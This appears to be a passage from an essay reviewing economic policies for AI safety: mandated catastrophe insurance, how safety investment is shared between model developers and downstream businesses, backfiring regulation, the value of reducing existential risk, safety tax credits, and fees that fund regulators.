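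Insurance also influences companies that fines fail to deter. A small company can escape a large fine by going bankrupt, so the threat of one gives it too little reason to be careful (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*). But an insurer collects its premium before any accident.

### Insuring the leading AI developers

Even a rich AI developer could cause more damage than it could pay for. Insurance can help cover that damage, but it can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect.

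Insurers can improve matters only where companies would otherwise take too little care. Companies may do so because bankruptcy limits what they can lose, competition pushes them to skimp on safety, or their founders are overconfident. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt people who aren't customers. Customers can stop buying a faulty product, but people who live near a nuclear plant can't protect themselves that way.

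Insurers need a reason to work at prevention. They try hardest when they cover a few large clients for large sums and specialize in one industry. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have an especially good record. Clear and strict liability also helps, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout cites research on cybersecurity in which insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information about their clients. An AI insurer that did this would make disclosure worse.

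Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if the law requires the right kind. He would require the few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more of coverage for specific catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Requiring many AI companies to carry $100 million of coverage that excludes disasters would achieve little. Developers couldn't meet Trout's requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent company. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell that much coverage, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint coverage if they didn't. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but didn't fund the research.

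The weakest part of this plan is the premium. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, since they have struggled to make that distinction in cybersecurity. Trout accepts that premiums might depend mainly on a company's size and the industries it serves. Such a premium would work much like a sales tax. It would discourage developers from releasing products too widely or too soon, but it wouldn't fall when they made a product safer. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lacked certain safeguards, as cyber insurers already do with clients that don't protect their logins properly. For now, those conditions would probably improve safety more than the premium would.

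A $2 billion policy also leaves out most of the harm from a very large disaster. If the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $2 million. Trout replies that above some level of damage, a higher limit probably wouldn't make anyone more careful. That is plausible for a company that would already be bankrupt, but with the limit in place, the premium can't make developers pay for the worst risks.

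### When a developer and its customers share the work

Many people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. A travel agency might use such a model for its booking chatbot, and both the developer and the agency can pay for training that stops the chatbot from giving bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several companies competing for sales. The developer invests in safety and then negotiates its fees, and its customers add their own safety training. Only the customers lose money directly when the model makes a mistake.

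Competition leads these customers to invest more than would maximize their industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Taking that business benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency's model gets about 53 percent more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit.

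More competitors can mean less safety, however. With five agencies instead of two, each spreads the cost over fewer sales, and under the same formulas each model gets 17 percent less safety data unless the developer makes up the difference. The developer may also invest too little, because its work helps every agency but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

Fines and subsidies can have the same effect on safety in this model. In the example, doubling the cost of accidents through fines would increase safety data by 41 percent, and so would a subsidy that halved the agencies' cost of collecting it. The fines would reduce the companies' profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while the subsidy would raise profits but need public money. Audits that enforce a minimum standard also raise investment if the standard is high enough to change behavior, although a very strict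 one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy for the developer, partly funded by higher taxes on the industry, might correct its underinvestment.

The comparison assumes that audits work perfectly, which they didn't for Gujarat's factories. It also leaves out catastrophic risk, which competition among businesses that use AI gives them little reason to prevent. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it would lose hardly any if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

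*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a badly placed rule can reduce safety. In one example, a developer and a customer agree in advance to share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each then pays for its own improvements, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The table shows the example in dollars and assumes they split the revenue equally.

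| Rule | Developer raises safety to | Customer raises it to | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and customer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

The rule for the customer alone sets a standard slightly below the safety level the two would have reached anyway, but it guarantees the developer a fairly safe product even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, and the customer has to make all the safety improvements needed to meet the standard. With rules for both, each can rely on the other to do its share, and both earn more than they would without regulation.

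Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference partly to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too, because Tsoy's developer negotiates its fees after investing and so earns more from a safer product, whereas Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue shares are fixed beforehand. Neither model has been tested against real companies. Still, a charge that fell only on businesses using AI, and disappeared once they met a modest standard, could have the same flaw. It would be safer to charge developers as well, and to keep lowering the charge as safety improved beyond the minimum.

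### How much safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that American agencies use when they set safety rules, about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

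Jones then models how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main version, the 1 percent risk arrives after ten years, and half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In slides from July 2025, Jones listed the evidence on this as an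 open question.

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with Jones. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise that much only if those sales reached about $10 trillion, a third of the US economy. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, could fund safety research, but doesn't propose a rate. The tax wouldn't reward any one developer for being careful, although the research might help all of them.

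At the same value of life, releasing a model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans would carry a charge of $340 billion, the expected harm. A developer that couldn't pay that probably couldn't pay $170 billion either, so halving the risk would save it nothing. This is another reason to forbid such a release instead of charging for it.

### Tax credits for safety work

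A government could pay for part of the work that reduces danger instead of charging for the danger. Trout mentions proposals for AI safety tax incentives from the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The main worry is that developers would collect the money for work they already do. A developer that spends $100 million a year on safety would receive $20 million from a 20 percent credit even if it changed nothing.

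The credit could apply only to spending above a baseline. With a baseline of $100 million, another $10 million of safety work would cost the government $2 million. But if the baseline is the developer's average spending in recent years, spending more now reduces its credits later. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less relevant as the developer grows.

Developers could also relabel ordinary work as safety research. China once cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending reached a set share of their sales. Zhao Chen and three co-authors estimated in 2021 that relabeled expenses made up about 24 percent of the research spending those companies reported. British tax officials estimated that error and fraud accounted for about a sixth of the cost of research tax relief in 2020–21.

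Research credits do lead to some new work, however. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared British companies just below and just above a size limit for generous tax relief. The companies that qualified later produced more patents, which can't be explained by companies relabeling office expenses as research.

A credit for AI safety would probably buy a similar mixture, with more relabeling. Much safety training also improves the product, and safety research has no measure like patent counts that would reveal relabeling. A narrower credit, such as one for payments to approved outside testers, would be easier to check because the testers would have invoices and reports. It would not cover useful research inside the company, but the government could use the savings to fund independent researchers directly.

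### Fees that pay the regulator

Charges on AI companies could also pay for the officials who oversee them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies since 1992 and used them to hire more reviewers, and its decisions became much faster. But the fees came with deadlines negotiated with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the deadlines were probably a bigger problem than the fees.

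Dependence on a few companies for revenue can be more dangerous. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, got its budget from the banks it supervised. A Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. Banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. The office identified serious problems at Washington Mutual for years but did little to make the bank fix them before it failed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

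An AI regulator might depend on even fewer companies. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would supply 20 percent of the budget. Congress could reduce their influence by fixing the budget in advance, making the fees compulsory and giving the regulator a reserve. Developers also shouldn't be able to choose among regulators.

The way a regulator charges can affect how thoroughly it checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills companies about $300 an hour to review their applications. This rewards a company for submitting a simple design and clear evidence, but it also means that every additional question adds to the company's bill. An AI regulator that billed by the hour would give developers a reason to resist further tests, while one that charged an annual fee would not.

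A regulator funded by a risk-based fee would lose money as AI became safer. The government could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers in proportion to risk. Suppose two equally risky developers each pay half of a $100 million budget. If one halves its risk, its fee falls to $33.3 million and its rival's rises to $66.7 million. If the rival then does the same, both pay $50 million again, and the regulator still has its full budget.
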